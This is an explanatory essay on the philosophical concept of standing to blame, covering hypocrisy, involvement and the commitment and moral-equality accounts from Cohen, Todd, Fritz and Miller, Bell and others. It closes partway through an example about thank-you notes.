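# Standing to Blame: Hypocrisy and When a Critic's Inconsistency Matters

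## What it means to lack standing to blame

In moral philosophy, standing to blame is a critic's entitlement to blame a person for a wrong. A critic can lack standing even if the person deserves the blame. People appeal to this idea when they answer critics who share the fault they are criticising with retorts such as "look who's talking" and "who are you to blame me?" Most of the philosophical work on standing to blame dates from the past twenty years.

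*Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?* (Yaure, 2025) takes an example from the literature in which a habitually late friend complains when someone else turns up late for coffee. The latecomer replies, "Look who's talking." The exchange raises at least three questions: whether it was inconsiderate to be late, whether the friend really believes that lateness matters, given how the friend behaves, and whether the friend is entitled to complain. Standing concerns only the third. The complaint may be out of place coming from this friend even if the latecomer was rude and the friend sincerely thinks so. Deciding whether the friend's record is also evidence about the friend's sincerity, or about whether lateness is wrong, requires a different sort of argument.

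### Blame and standing

Blame here means a belief that someone acted wrongly, together with an attitude such as resentment or indignation. The blamer may express it or keep it private.

Blaming someone takes more than believing that they did wrong. A conspirator can recognise that a partner's crime was wrong and simply admire how well the partner carried it out, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) points out. Philosophers disagree about what else blame requires. R. Jay Wallace, following P. F. Strawson, says it requires an emotion: resentment, indignation or guilt. George Sher objects that people can blame Nero for the burning of Rome without feeling anything towards him, and proposes instead a desire that the wrongdoer had not done it. For T. M. Scanlon, blame requires a change in how the blamer regards their relationship with the wrongdoer. Others identify blame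 by its function, for instance as protest. The choice affects what standing could be, because it sounds much odder to tell people that they are not entitled to believe something true and well supported than to tell them that they are not entitled to be indignant about it.

The target of blame must be blameworthy, and the critic must have standing, or be "blamerworthy", as the philosopher Marilyn Friedman puts it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends Linda Radzik's minimal reading, on which standing is just eligibility. An earthquake is not eligible for blame because it is not a moral agent, and some facts about critics may similarly make them ineligible to give it. The minimal reading leaves open whether standing is also a right, a privilege or an authority that a hypocrite once had and has lost, as many philosophers think.

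Yaure borrows a legal comparison from Justin Coates and Neal Tognazzini. The judgement that someone is blameworthy is like a verdict, the severity of the blame and the apology or amends it demands are like a sentence, and standing is like jurisdiction. A court can be right about the facts and propose a fitting penalty in a case it has no authority to hear.

### Four proposed conditions

What would a critic have to be like to have standing? Patrick Todd, in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), collects four conditions that philosophers have proposed:

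1. **Non-hypocrisy.** The blame is not hypocritical. Roughly, the critic does not blame others for a kind of wrong while excusing or ignoring it at home.
2. **Non-involvement.** The critic has no share of responsibility for the very act under criticism.
3. **Warrant.** The critic has good reason to believe that the person is blameworthy.
4. **Business.** The wrong is some of the critic's business.

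Writers often present these as four ways of losing the same thing. Todd thinks this is a mistake, and his argument rests on an example. Ian has a chauvinist habit of interrupting his partner, Ira. His friends Julius and Keegan aren't close enough to the couple to intervene, so Ian could fairly tell either one to mind his own business. But Keegan treats his own partner the same way, so Ian can also ask him, "who are you to blame me for this anyway?"

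The addition is a different complaint. In Todd's terms, both friends lack standing with Ian, while Keegan also lacks standing with morality. To bring out the difference Todd imagines that both men hold their tongues. Julius may still be inwardly indignant at how Ian treats Ira, and might even be at fault if he were not; only a rule against meddling keeps him from speaking. Keegan sits there thinking that he can't believe how bad this guy is. Todd finds that indignation out of place even if nobody ever learns of it. On this view the business condition governs the expression of blame, and the non-hypocrisy condition reaches further down, to the feeling. (Standing sceptics reply that Keegan's indignation is fine as it is, and that his only fault is his failure to turn any of it on himself.)

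The business condition matters in its own right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Radzik describes three situations in which only some people may appropriately blame: when people wrong themselves, when the wrong happens inside a special relationship such as a marriage or a friendship, and when an outsider's blame would get in the way of the victim's own vindication. Severity matters too. Neighbours hesitate to interfere with how a parent treats a child, but they stop hesitating once the treatment is bad enough.

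"None of your business" can also be a complaint about evidence. Yaure imagines a man who declares from his porch that one of his married neighbours, and not the other, is to blame for the rubbish that missed the morning collection. When the accused spouse tells him to stay out of it, part of the point may be that he fails the warrant condition, because he knows nothing about how the couple divide their chores. Yaure thinks much of what people say about standing is an indirect way of asking whether the blame is accurate and proportionate.

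Todd agrees that blaming on thin evidence is wrong, but argues persuasively that this has nothing to do with standing. A critic who has heard only rumours can fix the problem by finding out more, but Keegan cannot, because he has already seen Ian interrupt Ira. If Ian asks "who are you to blame me?" and Keegan lists what he saw, he has missed the point of the question. A defect that remains even when the critic has full knowledge of the other person's guilt must be something other than a lack of warrant.

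The remaining two defects are hypocrisy and involvement, which G. A. Cohen discussed together in the paper that led to much of the later debate.

### Cohen and the ambassador

Cohen was a political philosopher at Oxford who died in 2009. He gave the paper as a lecture to the Royal Institute of Philosophy in London in 2005, according to the *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of his writings. He published it as *Casting the First Stone: Who Can, and Who Can't, Condemn the Terrorists?* (2006).

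A BBC Radio 4 interview on 1 May 2003 prompted it. Zvi Shtauber, Israel's ambassador to the United Kingdom, said that the Palestinians surely had some legitimate grievances, but that "nothing can justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians". He added, "If they were attacking our soldiers it would be a different matter." A 21-year-old student from west London had just blown himself up at a Tel Aviv pub and killed three people, as JTA's *Brits’ Involvement in Tel Aviv Bomb Comes After Warnings About Islamists* (2003) reported the following day.

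Cohen asks whether Israel's ambassador was in a position to condemn terrorism, which is a separate question from whether terrorism is ever justified.

The question makes sense only if condemning is more than stating a moral truth. "Nothing can justify the deliberate targeting of innocent civilians" is true or false regardless of who says it, and a philosophy student could defend it in an essay without condemning anyone in particular. To condemn people is to act as their judge. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Cohen writes that someone who answers a critic with "where do you get off criticizing me for that?" denies the critic's right to make the criticism "in a posture of judgment", without affirming or denying that the criticism is sound.

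Cohen lists this move as one of three ways people try to silence a critic or soften a condemnation. The accused can deny having done the thing. She can admit it and offer a justification, or at least an excuse. Or she can leave both matters alone and attack the critic's standing as what Cohen calls a "good faith condemner" of the act. Cohen notes that in this third case the accused does not deny that the act deserves condemnation, but she need not agree that it does. She can decline to discuss the matter with this critic.

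### "Look who's talking" and "you're involved in it yourself"

The third way has two versions. Cohen called the first "look who's talking", "the pot calling the kettle black" and *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". In an example from his childhood, Shapiro asks Goldstein why he didn't come to the club last night, when everyone was expecting him. Goldstein answers that Shapiro failed to show up twice last week. Unless Shapiro can point to a relevant difference between the absences, he has lost some of his power to condemn, whether or not his criticism of Goldstein was sound.

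The proviso about a relevant difference matters because most real quarrels of this kind are about whether the two cases match. If Shapiro spent both evenings at a hospital bedside, for example, Goldstein's reply fails.

A *tu quoque* also differs slightly from a charge of hypocrisy. As Yaure reports, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen ties hypocrisy to what critics believe about themselves and *tu quoque* to what is true of them. If Shapiro had blamelessly lost track of his own absences, Goldstein's "you too" would be correct, but it would be harsh to call Shapiro a hypocrite. Lippert-Rasmussen holds that hypocrisy and being open to a *tu quoque* each undermine a critic's standing.

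In the second version, which Cohen calls "you're involved in it yourself", the critic bears some responsibility for the very act being criticized, but need not have done anything similar. In one of Cohen's examples, a Nazi superior orders a subordinate, on pain of death, to commit an atrocity. Even if the subordinate ought to disobey and accept death, the superior cannot condemn him for obeying.

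Ordering an act is only one way of being involved in it. In the passages Todd quotes, Cohen also lists asking someone to do it, forcing them to do it, leaving them no reasonable alternative, and giving them the means, perhaps by selling them the arms. A man who takes away his enemy's ordinary weapons and then complains about the foul ones the enemy turns to is open to this reply too. Cohen adds that the critic's contribution need not itself have been wrong. Todd disputes this because he thinks involvement matters only as a sign of something closer to hypocrisy.

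Both replies work only against particular critics, which distinguishes them from excuses. "He forced me to do it" can be an excuse, and if it succeeds, the speaker was not responsible and nobody may blame her. But she may mean something narrower, that she will accept this criticism from others but not from the man who forced her. She is challenging his standing only in this second case. Cohen therefore insists that third parties remain free to condemn. The superior cannot condemn the functionary who carried out his order, but the order does not make the functionary any less guilty, and Cohen writes that "he can nevertheless be condemned by us".

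Philosophers have since applied the involvement reply far beyond wartime cases. Gary Watson and Gustavo Beade, both discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ask whether a state can properly condemn offenders whose crimes stem partly from social deprivation that the state itself is responsible for. Nicola Lacey and Hanna Pickard answer that criminal law differs too sharply from personal relationships for the analogy between them to hold.

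### What follows for the ambassador

Shtauber's statement is open to both replies. According to the *Editor's Preface*, it matters whether those who condemn terrorism have committed atrocities as bad as the terrorists', and whether they are responsible for the injustice that gives the terrorists their cause. A Palestinian could answer the ambassador that Israel has also killed a great many civilians. An Israeli spokesman would then presumably stress the word "deliberate" and distinguish aiming at civilians from foreseeing that some will die in an attack on fighters. Whether that difference is big enough is the Shapiro and Goldstein question again, with far more at stake. The Palestinian could also answer that Israel created the grievance and left Palestinians without the means to fight its soldiers instead, which the ambassador said would be a different matter.

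Cohen thinks both the Israeli and Palestinian sides have a *tu quoque* charge to answer, since a group that attacks Israeli civilians invites the same retort when it condemns the killing of Palestinian civilians. He means that the charge needs an answer, not that it succeeds, and he draws no conclusion about the rights and wrongs of the conflict.

Cohen also limits what a successful challenge to a critic's standing achieves. The critic may still be right, since bombing a pub is an atrocity whether or not the ambassador has standing to condemn it. A critic without standing may also sometimes be right to condemn anyway, if doing so would save lives. Yaure counts Cohen among the philosophers who think a lack of standing is enough to make blame inappropriate. The exception for saving lives fits poorly with that reading, unless blame can be inappropriate and still be the right thing to say. It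 fits better with the position of Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller, who hold that lack of standing weighs heavily against blaming someone but is one consideration among several.

### Statman's reply

Cohen argued that Israel's condemnation was out of place. That argument was itself a condemnation, so we can also ask whether he had the standing to make it.

In *Casting the first stone* (2023), a reply to Cohen that reuses his title, Daniel Statman argues that Cohen's condemnation was ungrounded and motivated by anger. Cohen therefore had no standing to voice it, and the people he condemned were justified in disregarding it. More generally, Statman holds that condemnation lacks standing, and its targets have good reason to ignore it, when it isn't motivated by a genuine commitment to the values that count against the act. In a companion article, *Why disregarding hypocritical blame is appropriate*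 (2023), he gives two grounds for ignoring ill-motivated blame, that it is often unreliable and that people often compromise their self-respect by being willing even to consider it.

Statman uses neither of Cohen's two replies. He objects to Cohen's motive, so he does not need to show that Cohen had done something similar or had a hand in what the ambassador said. If Cohen's condemnation was ungrounded, it seems to have lacked warrant, which on Todd's view is a fault but not a loss of standing. The charge of anger comes closer to challenging Cohen's standing, but anger alone cannot disqualify a critic. On several leading accounts, blame is a form of anger, and people who care about a value tend to get angry when others betray it. Statman has to show that Cohen's anger took the place of a commitment to the relevant values rather than arising from one. That is a claim about Cohen's psychology,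 which is hard to establish from a published lecture. Even if Statman is right, Cohen's own first limit applies to Cohen, so what he wrote about the ambassador could still be true.

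## Why hypocrisy might remove standing

Pam asks a colleague to take on an important but tedious job, and he gets out of it by inventing a family obligation. A second colleague finds out and tells him indignantly that lying like that isn't OK, but he saw her tell Pam the same lie yesterday. Snedegar, who gives this example in *Explaining Loss of Standing to Blame*, thinks the man may dismiss her complaint. Her lie has no bearing on whether his was wrong, so we need some other explanation of why it would affect her standing.

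Snedegar sorts the answers into two kinds. Fault-based accounts hold that a hypocrite loses the standing to blame because of a moral fault, such as making an exception of herself. Relative moral status accounts hold that a critic has standing only if she is better than the person she blames, in the sense that she complies better with the norm in question. Being better in this sense doesn't imply that she matters more.

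Fault-based accounts seem more plausible at first. People often forfeit rights through their own failings, whereas a bare requirement that critics be better than the people they blame seems to restate what needs explaining. The two leading candidates for the fault are a denial that persons are equal (the moral equality account) and a lack of commitment to the values that condemn the act (the commitment account).

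### Wallace and the duty to examine oneself

R. Jay Wallace proposed a version of the moral equality account in 2010, and Patrick Todd quotes the core of it in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*. Wallace starts from the fact that blame is unpleasant to receive. Everyone has an interest in avoiding it, and morality protects that interest as long as they treat other people properly.

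Suppose a woman resents a friend's dishonesty, although she has regularly been dishonest with him and has never come to terms with it. She treats his dishonesty as permission to disregard his interest in avoiding blame, but acts as if her own interest still deserved protection. She therefore gives her interests more weight than his, which Wallace thinks violates the equal standing of persons. On his view, blaming someone commits the blamer to "critical self-scrutiny", so the woman's failure to face her past dishonesty disqualifies her, though the dishonesty alone would not.

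Todd objects that this explanation works only for blame that reaches its target. Wallace accepts that hypocritical blame is objectionable even when the blamer keeps it private, but private blame exposes nobody to social disapproval, so it cannot distribute disapproval unfairly. Todd also gives the example of King Joffrey, a villain in the television series *Game of Thrones*. A viewer who behaves as Joffrey does seems to lack standing to be indignant with him. But nobody can owe a fictional character anything, so the viewer's fault can't be a failure to give Joffrey something he is owed. Readers who doubt that anger at a fictional character is real blame can instead imagine a thief who is furious with shoplifters he wrongly believes are real.

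Todd thinks Wallace would face a dilemma if he kept the commitment to self-scrutiny but dropped the claim that blamers owe it to the people they blame. If blaming someone merely strengthens a general duty to examine oneself, a hypocrite may not be violating that duty on a given occasion. If each instance of blame creates a new duty to examine oneself, as each promise does to keep it, then innocent people violate it constantly. For example, someone whose friend forgot to collect her from the airport can be annoyed with him without first reviewing her own conduct.

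Todd is right about the airport, but the dilemma can be avoided. The stranded traveller would have blamed herself if she had been the one who forgot, and a hypocrite would not. The difference between them could be this disposition to blame oneself, rather than any act of self-examination.

### Fritz and Miller's argument from equality

Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller take this approach in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*. In their example, Jeff and Kate both cheat on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and Jeff then reproaches Kate for cheating. Fritz and Miller consider three accounts of what makes Jeff a hypocrite.

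On the first definition, H1, a person is hypocritical about a norm if he blames someone else for violating it and is himself blameworthy for violating it. But the charge of hypocrisy loses its force if Jeff is remorseful and blames himself too. H2 therefore adds that the hypocrite fails to blame himself. H2 also counts some people as hypocrites who aren't. Laura was once rude to a colleague and would have excused herself at the time. She has since become more considerate and has forgotten the incident, though she would blame herself if she remembered it. If she blames someone else for rudeness today, H2 makes her a hypocrite, even though she no longer makes any exception for herself.

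H3 requires a disposition instead of a lack of self-blame. A person is hypocritical about a norm if and only if he is blameworthy for violating it and has a *differential blaming disposition*, meaning that he is disposed to blame others for violating the norm but not disposed to blame himself, and has no justifiable reason for the difference.

It follows that how recently, how often and how seriously a critic has offended are only evidence of hypocrisy. Jeff is a hypocrite if he cheated twenty years ago and still excuses himself for it, but someone who keeps lying out of weakness of will and feels awful every time is not. A person can also lack standing before he has blamed anyone. In an example from *Two Problems of Self-Blame for Accounts of Moral Standing* (Fritz and Miller 2021), Cato and Danae are both unfaithful and unapologetic. When a friend warns Danae that Cato will be furious once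 he finds out, she can already answer that he has no right to blame her.

Fritz and Miller then argue from this disposition to the loss of a right:

1. A person who is hypocritical about a norm has a differential blaming disposition towards violations of it.
2. Anyone with that disposition rejects the impartiality of morality with respect to the norm.
3. Anyone who rejects the impartiality of morality in this way rejects the equality of persons with respect to the norm.
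4. Anyone who rejects the equality of persons in this way rejects what gives them the right to blame others for violating the norm.
5. Anyone who rejects what gives them this right forfeits it.
6. So the hypocrite forfeits the right to blame others for violating the norm.

Premise 1 follows from H3. The hypocrite can make the rejection in premise 2 implicitly, by being unwilling to be judged as he judges others, even if he has no theory about his own importance. Premise 3 holds because the equality of persons entails that morality is impartial, so denying that morality is impartial means denying that persons are equal.

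Premise 4 needs more argument. Every moral agent has the right to blame wrongdoers and is open to blame for doing wrong. Fritz and Miller think the best explanation is that we are all equally persons. The hypocrite wants to keep the right to blame without being open to blame, but both have the same basis.

Fritz and Miller support premise 5 with the case of a son who disowns his family and comes back years later to demand his inheritance. He had a claim to it because he was their son. On their view, he lost that claim by rejecting the relationship, whether or not he wanted to lose it. The principle exempts inalienable rights. Macalester Bell objects that petty and arrogant blamers seem to keep their standing. Fritz and Miller think their argument answers this challenge, because people can be petty or arrogant without denying equality.

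Premise 5 looks like the weakest step. In the inheritance case, the son damages the relationship his claim depends on by walking out. But a hypocrite who refuses to treat others as equals is still their equal, so he keeps the basis of his right to blame. Fritz and Miller need the refusal alone to remove that right, and the inheritance case doesn't show that it does.

Todd instead objects that the argument takes standing away from too many people. In one example, Olivia blames herself and everyone else for lying but never blames Paige, because she is infatuated with her. Like the hypocrite, Olivia treats people unequally for no good reason. Fritz and Miller accept that she therefore has no standing to blame anyone for lying, but they think someone whose blame merely varies with his mood keeps his standing.

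Todd imagines terrorists who have just attacked Paris telling their critics in the West that those critics were hardly troubled by a similar attack in Turkey ten months earlier. The accusation of bias may be fair, and the bias may be shameful, but it would be bizarre if it silenced the critics. If the terrorists said instead that their critics also murder civilians, the critics would have to deny it in order to go on condemning them.

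Todd also gives a smaller example, in which a man who always answers email promptly complains to Ellie about her late replies but never to Suilin, who is just as slow. Ellie's best answer is that he is using his right to complain unfairly, which implies that he has that right. This seems correct, and it counts heavily against the moral equality account. Olivia and Jeff are both at fault for treating people unequally, but only Jeff has broken the rule he is enforcing.

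### Todd's commitment account

Todd concludes that a person has standing if and only if they are committed to the values that condemn the act. Commitment requires at least endorsing the value as genuine and having some motivation to act on it. The man who answers his email promptly can blame Ellie because he cares about prompt replies, even though he is unfair about Suilin.

Todd uses the same idea to explain why people involved in a wrong often cannot condemn it. He imagines two commanders in a Nazi death camp, Steffen and Jonas, each of whom orders a soldier, Thomas, to investigate the fence and sound the alarm if he sees prisoners escaping. Thomas sees them and sounds the alarm, and the guards catch and execute them. Steffen is a typical commander and plainly cannot blame Thomas. Jonas secretly opposes the regime. He had to send someone to keep up appearances, but he picked Thomas because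 he thought him the most likely to show mercy. Jonas can tell Thomas that he should have disobeyed. Both commanders gave the same order and bear the same responsibility for it, so giving the order can't be why Steffen lacks standing.

Matt King offers a counterexample, which Todd quotes. Charlie knows that Linus is trying to lose weight and has a weakness for sweets, but takes him to dinner next door to a great ice cream shop. Linus gives in, and Charlie scolds him. King thinks that Charlie cannot fairly blame Linus, because Charlie helped cause the lapse, even though he may have done nothing wrong. Todd replies that when Linus naturally protests, "you know how important losing weight is to me", he is accusing Charlie of not caring enough about it. King allows that Charlie might have reasonably expected Linus to resist, or thought it important for him to face temptation. But Linus's protest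 would lose much of its force if he learned that Charlie had chosen the restaurant for either reason, which favours Todd.

The case of three shopkeepers tests whether a critic must have done the thing he condemns. Simon shoplifts from other shops. Sebastian has set out to do so several times, but his car broke down or the shop was shut. Samuel regrets that he has no car and no suitable targets within walking distance. Each is enraged to hear that someone has been stealing from his own shop. Todd thinks none of them has standing, because only luck separates them and a difference in moral standing can't depend on luck. H3 applies only to people who have violated the norm against theft, so it gives a different result for Sebastian and Samuel if neither has.

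A critic may have changed since doing what he now condemns. Paul, for example, left his wife and newborn child at 25 to tour the world. At 45 he has returned and is devoted to them, and he is indignant when he hears of another young man doing what he did. It seems fair to ask who Paul is to blame him. Todd answers that Paul has regained his standing, but that his past limits the form his blame can take. Paul can say that he was just as selfish and knows all the excuses, but not that he doesn't understand how anyone could do such a thing. People may take longer to trust his moral judgement again, as they would with a film critic who had raved about a terrible film, but Todd distinguishes that sort of reputation from standing.

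The commitment account handles these cases well, but Todd has no explanation of why a lack of commitment should remove standing. He suggests that the connection may simply be a fundamental fact.

### "You would have done the same"

Philosophers call it subjunctive hypocrisy when a critic blames someone for an act that the critic has not committed but would have committed in the same position. Todd finds two different ideas in the retort "you would have done the same". Said about a robbery, it can mean that the critic doesn't care about the victims either and just hasn't had the chance to rob them. On this reading, the critic actually lacks commitment. The retort can also mean that anyone raised as the robber was would have turned out like him, which casts doubt on whether he is fully to blame but has no special bearing on the critic.

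Jessica Isserow (2022) agrees that hypocrites lack standing because they lack commitment, but argues in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy* that they must have shown this lack somehow, though not necessarily by committing the same wrong. A man who routinely makes sexist remarks lacks standing to blame a senior colleague for passing over a deserving woman for promotion, even if he has never had the chance to do that himself. But a person does not lose standing because of a disposition they have never shown.

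She objects that the opposing view denies standing to far too many people. In Thomas Nagel's example, a German moved to Argentina on business in 1930 and lived harmlessly there, but might have become a concentration camp officer if he had stayed in Germany. If luck makes no difference to standing, and he has the same weakness of character as the men who became officers, he lacks standing to condemn them. Nobody knows how many harmless people are like him. Todd could reply that the officers are less culpable if practically everyone would have given in, but this doesn't help if only a third of people would have.

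Samuel's regret at having no car could count as showing a lack of commitment, so his case is not a clear test of the disagreement. A better test is a shopkeeper who would steal if a good opportunity came along, but who has never had one and has never thought about stealing. Todd has to say that the shopkeeper is not entitled to resent thieves, and Isserow's position seems easier to accept.

### Hypercrisy

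In 2020, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen raised a problem for the moral equality account using the reverse of hypocrisy, which he calls hypercrisy. Suppose Adrian blames himself severely for stealing $10 from a rich person, but only mildly disapproves when Beth steals everything a poor person owns. Adrian treats himself as lower than other people, which denies the equality of persons just as treating himself as higher would. Yet Beth surely can't dismiss his mild disapproval just because he is too hard on himself. If Adrian denies equality and keeps his standing, then denying equality is not what deprives hypocrites of theirs.

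Lippert-Rasmussen offers a version of the commitment account, on which hypocrites lose standing because they are not serious about the norm. Tierney argues in *Hypercrisy and Standing to Self-Blame* that hypercrisy is just as much of a problem for this version. A hypercrite who berates himself for tiny white lies but hardly minds other people's harmful deceptions may not care about honesty at all. He may loathe himself and use any excuse for punishment. If a hypocrite's indifference to his own violations shows that he isn't serious about the norm, then a hypercrite's indifference to other people's violations shows the same about him.

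Hannah Tierney argues that hypocrites lack standing to blame others but may blame themselves, and people do urge them to. Hypercrites, in her view, may blame others but lack standing to blame themselves as they do. Neither account predicts this further asymmetry.

Fritz and Miller reply that Adrian lacks standing to blame Beth. They point out that nobody has offered more than an intuition that he has it, whereas they have an argument that he doesn't. Adrian disrespects himself by going easier on Beth than on himself, and people may have obligations to themselves that they cannot waive. Fritz and Miller defend the commitment account in the same way, since taking a norm seriously includes responding to violations in proportion to their gravity. Hypocrites who need to blame themselves can regain standing by first becoming disposed to blame themselves equally, so the self-blame that follows is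 legitimate.

This is consistent but hard to accept. Beth has robbed a poor person of everything, and on this view she can tell Adrian that he has no right to object because he feels too guilty about $10. The intuition that she can't is at least as secure as premise 5 of the argument.

Todd's version of the commitment account is easier to defend than Lippert-Rasmussen's. It requires only that Adrian endorse the norm against theft and have some motivation to follow it. Adrian is racked with guilt over $10, so he probably meets both conditions. Tierney's self-loathing liar doesn't, but it is much less obvious that he has standing to blame anyone for lying.

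### "Let's see you do better"

If neither fault gives the right results, perhaps standing doesn't depend on a fault. Snedegar argues for this using cases in which the critic seems to have neither fault. In one, Frank thinks parents shouldn't gamble with large sums of money. He is also culpably gullible, and has just sent $25,000 to a supposed deposed prince, expecting a return that will pay for his children's education. The same day, he tells his brother off for putting a lot of money into a friend's business. Frank cares about the norm and will blame himself just as harshly when he learns the truth, but his brother can still challenge his standing to blame.

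Snedegar thinks a critic should have to be better than the wrongdoer because hostile blame demands that the wrongdoer express remorse to the critic. Complying gives the critic the power to decide whether to let the matter drop, much as an apology does for a victim. Someone who is no better than the wrongdoer has not earned that power. This explanation suits angry confrontations well, but it is less convincing for private blame, where Snedegar has to say that critics may be making demands they know nobody will hear.

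Todd has moved to the same side. *Let's See You Do Better* (2023) begins with a school art class. Lucy has drawn a terrible dragon, and Dan, who hasn't started his, says "Nice dragon Lucy!" She tells him to do better. His criticism stands if he then draws an impeccable dragon; otherwise he has to take it back. Lucy has done nothing immoral, so the rule that applies to Dan can't be specific to moral blame. Todd proposes a general norm that you may criticise someone by a standard only if you are better than them by that standard. Since blame is a type of criticism, this norm implies a non-hypocrisy condition on blame.

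Under this norm, blaming oneself equally is not enough. Todd imagines a vegetarian who gives in and orders meat, admits to feeling terrible about it, and then calls another lapsed vegetarian a "contemptible animal killer". She is not a hypocrite by Fritz and Miller's definition, but her outburst still seems out of place.

An obvious objection is that people who can't cook or paint criticise chefs and painters all the time. Todd replies that anyone may point out a defect, but that this is different from criticising the person responsible for it. He adds that an amateur who criticises a professional is really complaining that the professional is passing off substandard work as professional, which the amateur isn't doing. This reply works for complaints about a kitchen fitter's crooked tiles, but a critic can often redescribe his complaint until he satisfies the norm, which makes the norm rather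 flexible.

Dan's problem isn't a lack of commitment to good dragons, so the new norm seems to conflict with Todd's earlier account. Todd argues that, for moral blame, the norm and the account pick out the same people. A gardener can be fully committed to keeping her orchids alive and still fail because she lacks the skill. But morality requires only what is within our control, so a normal adult who was fully committed to not lying wouldn't lie. If commitment guarantees compliance, anyone who has broken the norm was not committed to it.

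This notion of commitment is much stronger than his original one, which required only some motivation. Snedegar objects that people seem to violate very often the norms they are committed to, and that weakness of will is arguably just such a violation.

Even with the stronger notion, the two accounts don't obviously match. Suppose one colleague lies about once a year and another lies every week. The new norm lets the first blame the second because she is better than he is, but the commitment account does not, because she isn't fully committed to honesty. The accounts also seem to disagree about Samuel, who has never stolen anything but has no commitment at all to leaving other people's goods alone. By his record, he is better than the shoplifter. Todd could answer that being better depends on what a person would do as well as on what he has done, but then Isserow's objection applies to the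 new norm too.

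## Whether loss of standing is real, and what it would permit

The accounts so far disagree about why hypocrites lose standing, but all assume that they do. Macalester Bell challenged that assumption in a 2013 essay, *The Standing to Blame: A Critique*. She grants that hypocrisy is a fault, but people also blame others in mean, petty, stingy and arrogant ways without seeming to lose their entitlement to blame. So the fact that hypocrisy is a fault, even an ugly one, isn't enough to show that hypocrites lose standing.

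Bell also thinks hypocritical blame can do some good. Blame can teach wrongdoers something, push them to improve, and keep the blamer from condoning what they did. Tognazzini, in *On Losing One's Moral Voice*, quotes her remark that "we can learn from the morally corrupt". An alcoholic who tells a friend to drink less may know especially well what drinking does to a family. Bell thinks blame is appropriate if it fits the wrong and serves one of its purposes. People who respond by bringing up the critic's record attack the person instead of considering the criticism.

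### Does forfeiture answer Bell?

In *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, Fritz and Miller (2019) claim to have the only direct answer to Bell. They argue that hypocrites forfeit the right to blame because they reject the equality of persons, on which that right is based. Petty and arrogant people need not reject that equality.

They defend the claim about where the right to blame comes from by ruling out two alternatives. First, they argue that people don't have to be virtuous to have the right. When a federal jail in Brooklyn went without power for a week in the bitter cold of early 2019, the prisoners had a right to be angry with the warden, whatever crimes they had committed. Second, they argue that the right doesn't come from a special relationship, since you can blame a stranger who shoves you in the street.

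This is a decent case that people have the right to blame simply as persons. It does less to show that they can forfeit that right, and the 2019 paper mostly restates that step. Arrogance is also a bigger problem for the argument than Fritz and Miller allow. A landowner might regard his tenants as lesser beings, yet be scrupulously honest and blame himself for a lie as readily as he would blame them. He doesn't have the hypocrite's uneven disposition to blame, so their argument leaves his standing intact. But he rejects the equality of persons far more openly than Jeff, who cheated on the LSAT and merely excuses himself. If rejecting equality forfeits the right to blame, the landowner should lose it too, and arrogance sometimes removes standing after all. If he keeps the right, rejecting equality isn't enough to forfeit it.

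Fritz and Miller could reply that the landowner rejects equality in general but not with respect to the norm against lying. But it is hard to see why the hypocrite should lose the right to blame for a narrower rejection of equality when the landowner keeps it. They have found a real difference between hypocrisy and pettiness, but they haven't shown that it removes that right.

### Is the missing self-blame the only fault?

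The simplest sceptical position is that a hypocrite's only fault is the missing self-blame, so he should add some blame rather than withdraw any.

Todd objects to Fritz and Miller that the man who complains about Ellie's slow emails but not Suilin's has a right to complain and uses it unfairly. This seems at first to help the sceptic. Fritz and Miller reply that an unfair disposition might remove a right altogether. They find it plausible that nobody has the right to administer capital punishment unless they are disposed to administer it fairly. The sceptic can side with Todd and go further, suggesting that the hypocrite may also have a right to blame and just be using it unfairly.

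But suppose the man is as slow to answer email as Ellie is, and excuses himself instead of Suilin. Ellie can now complain of more than selective enforcement. She may well owe an explanation to the colleagues she kept waiting, but it seems odd that she should owe him one. He makes one unfair exception in each version, yet her reply changes. This favours Todd's view over the sceptic's and over Fritz and Miller's, although a determined sceptic may not share the intuition.

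Another test is to supply the missing self-blame and see whether the problem goes away. Tognazzini imagines Barack Obama rebuking a Republican colleague for opposing same-sex marriage, shortly after announcing in 2012 that he had come to support it. Even if Obama sincerely regrets his earlier view and blames himself for it, Tognazzini thinks the rebuke would be out of place. He thinks Obama should instead say that he used to feel the same way and offer to explain why he changed his mind. If that is right, a lack of self-blame is not the only thing that can make such a rebuke inappropriate.

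### Explaining the retort without a lost right

Matt King (2019) thinks hypocrites get their priorities wrong, because they attend to other people's faults when they should attend to their own. According to Yaure, King holds that this can make their blame unjustified in the circumstances but doesn't show that they have no right to blame. On this view, "look who's talking" directs the habitually late friend to the more serious problem, her own lateness. King's view also explains why a critic's record matters less in an emergency. If your friend is about to drive home drunk, that needs your attention first, even if you did the same last week.

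But a critic with the wrong priorities isn't always open to the retort "who are you to blame me?" A doctor who scolds a neighbour about noise when he should be seeing patients has his priorities badly wrong. The neighbour can tell him to get back to work, but she can't use that retort unless he is noisy too.

Daniela Dover (2019) denies that any general norm forbids people to criticise what they also do. In her view, as Reis-Dennis (2025) explains it in *Blame's Topography*, legitimate complaints about such criticism are really about separate faults, such as weakness of will or self-indulgence in the critic's behaviour, or harshness or priggishness in the criticism. One of Dover's own examples is a problem for this view. O'Brien and Whelan (2023), in *Hypocrisy in Politics*, recount her discussion of Larry Craig, a US senator who had backed anti-gay measures before he was accused of soliciting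 sex in a men's bathroom. Many liberals were disgusted by his hypocrisy although they had no objection to gay sex. Dover takes this to show that people who complain of hypocrisy often have no interest in reforming the behaviour. But these liberals already opposed Craig's politics, so their new disgust seems to have been at the combination of his politics and his alleged conduct.

Reis-Dennis agrees with Dover that there is no general norm, but thinks people do object to the combination when the critic expresses certain emotions. He calls blame for something the blamer has also done "impure", because it need not be hypocritical. In his example, a newlywed couple have divided up their thank-you notes. The husband puts his off for months and feels so guilty that he can hardly look at the presents. As he finally sits down to write, his wife walks in and groans that she should get started on hers.

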